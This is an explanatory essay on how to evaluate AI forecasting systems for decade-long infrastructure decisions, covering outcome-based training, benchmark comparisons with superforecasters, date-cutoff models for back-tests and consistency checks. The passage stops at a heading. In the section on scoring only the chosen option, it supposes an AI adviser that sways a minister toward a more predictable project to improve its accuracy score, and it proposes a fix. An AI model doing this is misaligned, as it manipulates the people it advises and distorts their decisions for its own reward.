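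Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. An automated system at their forecasting company generated the questions from news, and the answers arrived days to several weeks after the forecast date. They used the log score, which is

$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Higher is better. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities on average, but it is much harsher on confident mistakes. If something doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% instead of 90% doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier score only rises from 0.81 to 0.98.

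The model answered each question four times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the four. Suppose the answers were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for an event with a 70% chance of happening. Positive numbers below mean that training makes an answer more likely.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
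| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

If an event with a 70% chance of happening does happen, training rewards an overconfident forecast of 90% more than the correct forecast of 70%. The correct forecast earns more reward only on average, over many such questions. A model trained on a ministry's five railways a year would learn mostly from luck.

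The last column shows the effect of dividing the scores for each question by their standard deviation, as the usual version of this training method also does. This would reinforce the 90% answer most. Turtel and colleagues left that step out. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the division can distort the probabilities a model learns to report. In the paper's experiments, it made the probabilities worse while hardly changing how often the model picked the right outcome, so an auditor who counted only right and wrong answers would have missed the damage.

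AlphaBet trains a model to search for news and to forecast. Its questions come from Polymarket, a betting site, and many have more than two possible answers. The Brier score for such a question adds up the errors on every answer, so all the AlphaBet rows below have higher scores.

| Test | Equal odds for every answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-as-Label, 293 questions written by people | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
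| Future-as-Label, 500 generated questions | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| AlphaBet, 230 Polymarket events | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| AlphaBet, the FutureX benchmark | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

Training clearly helped, but both models were poor forecasters to begin with. On the questions written by people, Qwen3-32B was barely better before training than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small open model trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, forecasting 7 to 90 days ahead, beat every leading model tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But answering 50% to all 265 test questions would have scored 0.250, better than both. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers had dropped any that the market priced as nearly settled, yet the market itself still scored 0.189.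 Training made the model's stated probabilities match actual frequencies more closely, which is useful, but left it with little ability to tell which events would happen.

All these systems need thousands of outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues thought waiting for new events would take too long, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) they used language models to turn about 248,000 past news articles into 52,183 questions. The questions ask for names and places because bad reasoning leads to the right answer on a yes-or-no question about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Developers could write ten-year questions from old newspapers in the same way, but most of the answers are already in a current model's training data.

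### Several forecasts from one outcome

AlphaBet gets more training out of each event by having the model forecast it on several dates, using only the news available by then. For the rail link, a system could forecast the final cost every year from 2026 to 2035, and all ten forecasts could be scored against the 2036 accounts. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way, and the model trained on them did better than one trained on a single date per event, probably because it practised on both the thin evidence available early and the fuller evidence available later.

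For an auditor, though, the extra forecasts add very little. If the contractors hit bad ground in 2034, all the earlier low forecasts turn out wrong together. With $n$ events, $m$ forecasts of each and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores for the same event, the number of independent forecasts they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If tasks about the same event have a correlation of 0.8, AlphaBet's 3,965 tasks provide about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, not many more than the 1,028 events they cover. When testing their model, Ye and colleagues allow for this by treating all the forecasts of an event as one cluster. For the same reason, an auditor who needs 32 completed railways can't use ten forecasts for each of four railways instead.

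### Level with the best people

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI and human forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The p-value for the overall difference between that system and the superforecasters was 0.41. The institute's word "likely" seems right, because failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal.

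Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute has to compare people and machines on different questions, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the questions governments ask. Forecasters could also see the market price, and forecasts from an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with it.

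*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), examined the last objection using the benchmark's own data. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so access to prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system scored level with them.

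There is no market price for a railway's cost in 2036, so anyone who wants advice on building one needs to know how well models forecast without a price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Afifi and colleagues likewise found that hiding the price made every model's forecasts worse, and that the loss was several times larger than any gain from their training.

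A more recent comparison avoids the old human baseline. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best ten bots scored against ten professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
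| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a ministry can't assume that every AI forecaster is good enough. But ForecastBench and Metaculus have different weaknesses and similar results, so the evidence for rough parity on short-term questions is fairly convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published as of early December.

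### Habits that work for a month

These comparisons cover short periods. For instance, the Metaculus questions for spring 2026 all resolved between January and May. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that answering such questions may give forecasters habits that fail over longer periods, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think.

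Some arithmetic shows why short-term scores might not reveal the problem. Imagine that a planned railway has a 2% chance each month of a major redesign. A forecaster who always answers 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.0200 on monthly questions, and one who correctly answers 2% gets 0.0196. Training would barely distinguish them. Over ten years, the chance of at least one redesign is

$$1-0.98^{120}\approx 91\%$$

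The forecaster who still answers 0% now scores 0.91 on average, while one who answers 91% scores 0.08. A system could therefore score very well on thousands of monthly questions and be nearly useless on the ten-year question.

Forecasts of AI progress may be an example of this habit failing, even over a few months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence, but Alexander also reports that such forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

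In the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that identified the original superforecasters, most questions ran for one to six months, but some ran longer. Muehlhauser (2019), reviewing long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that the superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at 375 days. So at least some people's skill lasts a year, which is a tenth of the time needed for the rail link.

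In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of them. The two groups were about equally accurate, so their short-term scores gave no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

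### Judgments from 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on longer periods. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters specialised in these subjects, and the others were highly educated generalists. They answered anonymously and took about a minute per country.

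The researchers scored the answers in 2022, using a measure on which lower scores are better. As a benchmark, they calculated the score for always forecasting the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
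| Nuclear weapons: average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists kept their lead over the other forecasters for 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers in that time and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When specialists gave a country a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

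On borders, specialist knowledge made no measurable difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. Even at 25 years, everyone did somewhat better than they would have by predicting the average frequency. This is evidence that people can forecast politics that far ahead, though the researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

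The evidence for the nuclear specialists' lead is weaker than its p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate results, but only ten involve a country that became a declared nuclear power. Five of those are for Pakistan, and the rest are for India and North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests followed India's, so even these three countries aren't independent. AlphaBet's dated forecasts have the same problem, though with a thousand events rather than three.

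Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the specialists' lead depended on luck. If Iran had also obtained the bomb, the specialists would have stayed ahead. But the 1997 group had also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the specialists gave 5% on average against 13% for the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. One outcome can't show whether 5% was a good estimate or a lucky one.

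Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because bomb engineering follows well-understood principles, while the causes of border changes do not. This is plausible, although they proposed it after seeing the results. If the explanation applies more widely, an adviser's forecast of construction costs might be more reliable than its forecast of where people will live and work in 2036. The group that was ahead after five years was still ahead after 25, which offers some hope that skill at shorter forecasts carries over to longer ones. But five years is far longer than the periods covered by the questions used to train AI forecasters.

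### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser found very little to learn from other old forecasts when he tried to score them for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-term forecasts about its own grants. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be marked right or wrong until somebody decides what counts as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1980 somebody forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave figures only for other years, and it isn't clear what counts as a city.

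Even clear, checkable forecasts usually came without probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. When one method did better than another, it was rarely possible to work out why.

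A ministry can avoid most of these problems by spending an hour on them in 2026. For the rail link, it would write down which costs count and in what year's prices, who will count the passengers, and what probability the system gives to each range of outcomes. It would also store a simple reference class forecast for comparison and name the office that will do the scoring in 2036. It should keep the raw definitions too, because an agency may change a statistic or stop collecting it before then.

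### The option nobody took

A system with a perfect record of forecasting events could still give bad advice. The minister needs to know what difference the railway will make, and a forecaster can be right about what will happen in towns with railways while being completely wrong about how much the railways changed.

In a hypothetical example, 100 towns want a railway, and half are growing while half are declining. Employment will rise in 80% of the growing towns and 20% of the declining ones, with or without a railway. The ministry tends to build in growing towns.

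| | Railway built | No railway |
|---|---|---|
| Growing towns where employment rises | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Declining towns where employment rises | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All towns where employment rises | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A system that forecast a 68% chance of rising employment where the ministry builds, and 32% where it doesn't, would be perfectly calibrated. But a minister who took the gap as the effect of a railway would expect building one to raise the chance by 36 points, when it wouldn't raise it at all. Outcome-based training can't correct this, because both forecasts match how often employment rises.

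The gap disappears if the system makes separate forecasts for growing and declining towns. Alexander reports that forecasting researchers see this as a possible route to causal forecasts. An AI system could easily combine forecasts for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which would be impractical for a person. However, this corrects only for factors that somebody has thought of. If officials approve railways where they privately expect a new factory to open, the approval is still a sign of growth that the railway didn't cause.

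Current systems may struggle even with the simpler question of what will happen if the ministry approves. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now measuring conditional and causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on, so they can observe the results of both options. A system that fails in the game probably can't be trusted on railways, but success would be limited evidence because the game is much simpler than the real world.

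In real decisions, the forecast for the rejected option never gets a score. If the ministry builds the railway, the adviser could have halved its estimate of the bus network's benefits without any penalty. A lottery like Riverside County's would reveal both outcomes, but ministries don't allocate railways by lottery.

Scoring only the chosen option also gives the adviser a reason to influence the choice. If the railway has a 50% chance of staying within budget and the bus network has a 95% chance, the best average Brier score available is 0.25 for the railway and about 0.05 for the buses. A system that is rewarded for accuracy and can sway the minister would do better by recommending the buses, even if the railway were worth far more. The ministry can remove much of this incentive by rewarding only the improvement over a simple forecast from the reference class. If bus networks nearly always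 stay within budget, the adviser earns almost nothing for predicting that this one will.

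## Back-testing with language models that know nothing after a fixed date

Open Philanthropy found that few old ten-year forecasts are precise enough to score, but a language model that has read nothing written after a given date could produce new forecasts as of that date. An auditor could take a model whose training data stops at the end of 2013, give it a railway's business case from early 2014, ask what the railway will cost, and compare the answer with the accounts ten years later. This is a back-test, in which a forecaster answers questions about past events using only what people knew beforehand. The test fails if the forecaster has information from after the forecast date, a problem researchers call look-ahead leakage.

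Today's commercial models are unsuitable for back-testing because their training data cover the years in question. Telling a modern model to forget those years is easier than training one without the later text, but less reliable. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model its memory ends on 31 December of a given year. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite a finding that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

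### Building a model that stops in 2013

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted a public collection of web pages by the date a crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

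The second stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, can easily introduce later facts because the usual examples come from recent writers or models. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's pages into about 60,000 questions and answers. A script then rejected any pair with a word that was neither in the source page nor on a list of connecting words.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, had already built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, one for every year from 1999 to 2024. For the second stage, they kept about 425,000 existing examples that GPT-4.1 had classified with full confidence as needing no knowledge from after 1999.

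The larger PIT-4B comes from Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. They trained a model of 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. This is cheaper than starting again for every year, but the 2013 copy comes from early in the run and has seen only a fraction of the text. (An even larger dated model, by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters, but its cutoff rules out modern business cases.)

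All three families are weak by current standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their 2024 versions and for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model about the size of PIT-4B. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. ARC-easy has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. The MMLU scores are from Yan and colleagues, and the others are from Kelly and colleagues.

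| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 44 | 53 | 25 |
| DatedGPT | 53 | 52 | 24 |
| PIT-4B | 72 | 54 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76 | 82 | – |

The performance gap from eliminating look-ahead is 27 points on science questions. It is smaller on HellaSwag, where Kelly and colleagues' description of the loss as "very little" is nearly accurate. All three dated models do no better on MMLU's four-option questions than the 25% expected from guessing. PIT-4B and DatedGPT also handle only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, while a business case can run to hundreds of pages.

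### Checking the cutoff

He and colleagues tested every version of their model on six American presidents and six major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The models got all 149 questions about the period after their cutoffs wrong. This is reassuring, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model never saw the right one. The models also got 16 of 83 questions wrong about presidents from before their cutoffs, and every version from 2015 to 2024 gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election. Nor would the test detect a single later article in the training data, such as one reporting a railway's final cost. Luo and colleagues built a much larger test, with 2,344 events, for their 1913 model.

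Yan and colleagues instead measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They tested the 2020 model on company headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. Perplexity began rising around the cutoff and kept rising, as expected if the training data contained nothing later. They found the same pattern in the models for the other years.

Perplexity gives only a rough estimate of a model's cutoff date, though. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that estimates based on perplexity missed the true cutoffs of 13 models by 2.71 years on average. For one model, OLMo-7B, the estimate was early 2020, although the training data ran to early 2023. An auditor who trusted that estimate would have back-tested the model on three years of events already covered in its training data. This error matters less for DatedGPT because its developers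 controlled the training data and needed perplexity only to confirm the cutoff.

### Three kinds of leakage

Even when a model knows nothing after the cutoff date, the choice of test questions can reveal the answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a back-test in 2025 can include this question because the answer is known to be no. A yes would not have been possible until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

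If an auditor in 2026 asks whether railways approved in 2014 will open by 2030, and keeps only the questions with known answers, nearly all the answers will be yes, because railways that haven't opened still have until 2030. A model that always predicts yes would then appear very accurate. Questions written from later news can give away even more about the answer. Paleka and colleagues found one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

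Search engines are a second source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although the date became politically famous only with the Capitol riot of 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another, about the Electoral College, was presumably genuine but ranked highly because of later events. In a project back-test, a search for a railway that later flooded might rank an obscure 2013 groundwater report first, and the forecaster would then see an authentic document that no official would have noticed at the time.

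The third problem is that a model's stated cutoff can be wrong. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit. *FinCutBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's financial knowledge ran about four months past its stated cutoff, while the stated dates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were accurate.

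### Does knowing the future improve forecasts?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model trained on later text does better in a back-test. Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 sets of company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. With the model from the previous year, a reading one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was modestly higher, at 0.330, with the 2024 model, which had seen text from the whole period. The paper's main figure, a premium of 0.264 points, is instead the return associated with the part of the 2024 model's reading that differed from the earlier model's.

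Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, found that later data usually made forecasts worse. They used models trained on share returns instead of text, with a separate version for each year, to forecast returns in 14 stock markets one to twelve months ahead. Every version received the same past returns. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the American market, versions trained on data from after the forecast date had larger errors than the version that stopped before it. The median difference was 5.9% of the error from forecasting the historical average. Models trained on returns from around the world gave more mixed results, with a small median gain from later data for the American market.

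Their explanation is a piece of algebra. If $e$ is the error of the honest forecast and $r$ is the change that later training makes to it, the new squared error is

$$(e-r)^2=e^2-2er+r^2$$

so later training helps on average only if $2\,\mathbb{E}[er]>\mathbb{E}[r^2]$. Suppose a dated model forecasts a 20% overrun for a railway that overruns by 30%. Raising the forecast by 10 points makes it perfect, but raising it by 25 makes it worse than before. Later data changed the share forecasts a lot, but not reliably in the right direction.

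Arunkumar and colleagues distinguished whether models remember past outcomes from whether that memory affects their forecasts. They gave models a quarter between 2000 and 2024, with no other information, and asked whether the American economy had grown at an annual rate above 2%. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 normally means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Models that could not have known most of the answers still scored up to 0.64, because their general expectations about dates and eras happened to match the outcomes. A model's score should therefore be compared with that of a memory-free model rather than with chance. By that comparison, six of seven modern models remembered which years had strong growth.

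They then had the models read statements from the US Federal Reserve and used the readings to forecast growth. Memory did not detectably improve the forecasts, but the test was too weak to rule out an improvement. The estimated gains were a few percent of the typical error, and with only 50 quarters of data, the researchers could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 9% to 13%.

Neither study is very reassuring for projects. The final cost of the Edinburgh tram is a single number that newspapers have printed many times, and a model that has memorised it can give the right figure without any forecasting skill. A model that has learned patterns from later share prices, by contrast, has not necessarily been trained on the answer to any question. Chen and colleagues also point out that even where later data do no measurable harm, the forecast still isn't one that somebody could have made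 at the time.

### A ten-year back-test, step by step

The auditor would start by using a government's 2014 budget papers to list every project it approved that year, because a list of completed projects would leave out the slow and cancelled ones. The auditor would choose 2014 because a model with a 2013 cutoff may have seen pages copied as late as December 2013.

Next, the auditor would collect each business case as it stood at approval. Later editions may contain revised figures, as with Enron, which in 2002 restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer show the original versions. The dated model should receive only the original versions of the business cases and have no access to a search engine.

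Someone then has to cut hundreds of pages down to about 1,500 words. A modern model would do this well, but it might pick out the risks that later materialised. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one mechanical rule to every central bank document, such as taking the first 2,500 characters of a given section. A similar rule that takes the summary, the cost table and the start of the risk chapter would work here, though somewhat crudely.

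The questions need answers that are known for every project. "What will the final cost be?" has no answer while construction is still under way. "By the end of 2024, will the government have spent more than 140% of the estimate, in constant prices?" has an answer even for a cancelled project. A slow project could stay below that threshold because it hasn't spent the money yet, so there should be a second question about whether it has opened. Questions about success also need measured results, because official verdicts may not be good enough. *Minding the Gap*, by Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon, found that aid donors' own ratings of their projects reveal little about the projects' contribution to development.

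Small models follow instructions poorly, so the auditor should not rely on them to write out a probability. Arunkumar and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two one-word answers. They subtracted the result for a blank document to remove a general preference for one word, and discarded readings when three wordings of the question gave conflicting results. The auditor could use projects that finished before 2014 to convert such readings into forecasts.

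Finally, the auditor needs something to compare the scores with. The British uplifts of 2004 are a good baseline because officials already had them. They imply a 50% chance that a railway overruns by more than 40%, and a chance of between 10% and 20% for a road. A later model from the same family, and a version of the test with only each project's name and date, would reveal how much memory contributes. Brier scores for the spending question might look like this (the numbers are invented):

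| Forecaster | With the 2014 documents | With only the name and date |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 2013 cutoff | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Model with a 2024 cutoff | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| British uplifts of 2004 | 0.19 | – |

The 2024 model has the best score, but it does almost as well without the documents, so most of its lead comes from memory. The 2013 model does somewhat better with the documents but doesn't beat a simple table of past overruns. Without the second column and the last row, the auditor could have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

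The test would need about 350 projects to detect an average difference of 0.03 between two forecasters' Brier scores. This figure comes from the formula used earlier for cost bias and assumes that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 from project to project. Few governments approve that many large projects in a year, so the auditor would have to combine projects from several countries or years, using the matching dated model for each year.

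### The nearest attempts so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on infrastructure decisions. Yan, He, Kelly and their colleagues all tested their models on share prices, where outcomes arrive the next day or month. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lets researchers replay past events for forecasting systems, but its test period begins in March 2026.

Goldemberg and colleagues came closer to the subject with a machine learning model trained on World Bank projects. According to MIT GOV/LAB, a research group that worked with one of them, the model predicted results in a project's sector, such as health or education, five years after the project ended. But they converted the project documents into numbers with recent language models, which had presumably been trained on text from after many of the projects finished. That may not have mattered for their purpose, but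 a back-test would have to rule it out.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of registered studies from their descriptions. More capable models seemed to do better, but they could be tested on fewer studies because fewer results had appeared since their cutoffs. This trade-off is extreme for ten-year forecasts, because the models strong enough to be useful are all too recent to check against ten-year outcomes.

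### What a good score would not prove

Because of the gap in ability, a back-test can't certify the adviser a ministry actually uses. If DatedGPT fails to foresee an overrun, a better model might have found a warning in the same documents. A success is more informative because it shows that the documents contained enough information for even a weak model to foresee the overrun. He and colleagues similarly describe their results on share prices as a conservative lower bound.

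A dated model is better suited to testing a training method. A developer could take two copies of the 2013 model, train one on officials' immediate ratings and the other on the outcomes of projects finished by 2013, and compare how accurately they forecast the following decade. If the copy trained on ratings became more optimistic and less accurate, that would be a reason to distrust the same method in a larger model. It wouldn't prove that the larger model had the same fault, and models this small may be too limited for the two methods to produce different results.

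Slow projects remain a problem even when the list includes them. Some of those approved in 2014 will still have no final cost, and those that opened late will have few passenger figures. So evidence on benefits would come mainly from projects that opened quickly, and the pandemic distorted much of it.

Developers can also overfit the test by reporting only their best result. With the same spread as before, the best of 100 equally good versions of an adviser, tried on 50 projects, will look about 0.07 better than it is if the versions' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is still 0.02, which is most of the lead the auditor was hoping to detect. Because developers know what happened after 2014, they may also prompt the model to consider pandemics. The auditor should keep some of the projects secret and test only one final version on them.

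Hundreds of projects from one decade share the same few big surprises. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can top a benchmark by betting on one uncertain event, such as an election, and making its other forecasts consistent with that bet. An adviser that always expected passenger numbers to collapse would look prescient about 2020 if tested on 2014 to 2024, but it might be badly wrong about 2036. An auditor could partly check for this by testing the same method on projects approved in 2000 and in 2010, using the 1999 and 2009 versions of ChronoGPT, whose training data end just before those years. A method that worked in both decades would deserve more trust, although two decades are a very small sample.

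## Checking forecasts for 2028 by their consistency

Ten-year back-tests only work on models that are too weak for a ministry to use, but officials can test a current system's forecasts for 2036 now by looking for ones that contradict each other. If a system gives the rail link a 50% chance of opening on time and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of opening late, at least one of those figures is wrong, whatever happens in 2036.

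Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using consistency checks to find mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can verify. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%, though neither should have made any difference. A contradiction therefore proves that a system has made a mistake, but not that it is bad overall.

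In a test of GPT-4's forecasts, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases. On questions involving conditional probabilities, its answers were badly inconsistent 59% of the time.

### Three checks on a railway

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten checks. These three are the easiest to apply to the rail link:

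| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | On time 50%, late 60% |
| Consequence | If one event implies another, it can't be more likely | Open by 2035 50%, open by 2036 40% |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | On time 50%, within budget if on time 70%, both 20% |

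The others cover rewordings of the same question and further combinations of events.

The conditional check can find contradictions that are hard to notice. Suppose officials ask about the rail link in four separate sessions. The system gives a 50% chance of finishing on time, a 30% chance of finishing within budget, a 20% chance of both, and a 70% chance of finishing within budget if the railway is on time. Each answer is plausible, and the first three are compatible. But the first and last answers together imply a 35% chance of both (70% of 50%), which is higher than the 20% the system gave for both and even higher than the 30% it gave for finishing within budget at all.

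Officials could remove the contradiction by lowering the 70% to 40%, or by lowering the chance of finishing on time to 29%. They could also raise the chance of finishing within budget, and raise the chance of finishing both on time and within budget to 35%. The minister would learn something different about the railway in each case, and the check can't show which repair is right.

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other can both be correct. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method doesn't cover forecasts that change the outcome. If a forecast of delay leads the ministry to hire more engineers, the system could correctly give an 80% chance of delay before officials read the forecast and 40% afterwards. The questions therefore have to specify whether anyone will act on the answers.

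### The sure profit

A rounding error and a serious contradiction both break the rules, so Paleka and colleagues measure how large each contradiction is. They treat the forecasts as a bookmaker's prices. If the system's prices are 50p for a bet that pays £1 when the railway is on time and 60p for one that pays £1 when it is late, somebody could sell it both bets for £1.10. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the seller is certain to make 10p. Traders call this riskless profit arbitrage.

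At fixed prices, the seller could repeat the trade forever. The researchers instead imagine a bookmaker whose prices move as people bet. A bettor who moves a price from $q$ to $p$ earns $\ln(p/q)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event with forecast $a$ and its opposite with forecast $b$, it is

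$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

$$V=-2\ln(0.447+0.548)\approx 0.01$$

The bettor moves the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the railway is on time, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is late, the bettor gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. The profit is about 0.01 either way. Replacing the two forecasts with the bettor's prices would be certain to improve their combined log score by the same amount.

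Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Under their measure, the same gap yields a larger profit when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% for on time and 1% for late also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the profit is 0.057, because one forecast implies an 11% chance of delay and the other a 1% chance. The contradiction among the rail link's conditional forecasts yields a profit of 0.029, which also counts as a failure.

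### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

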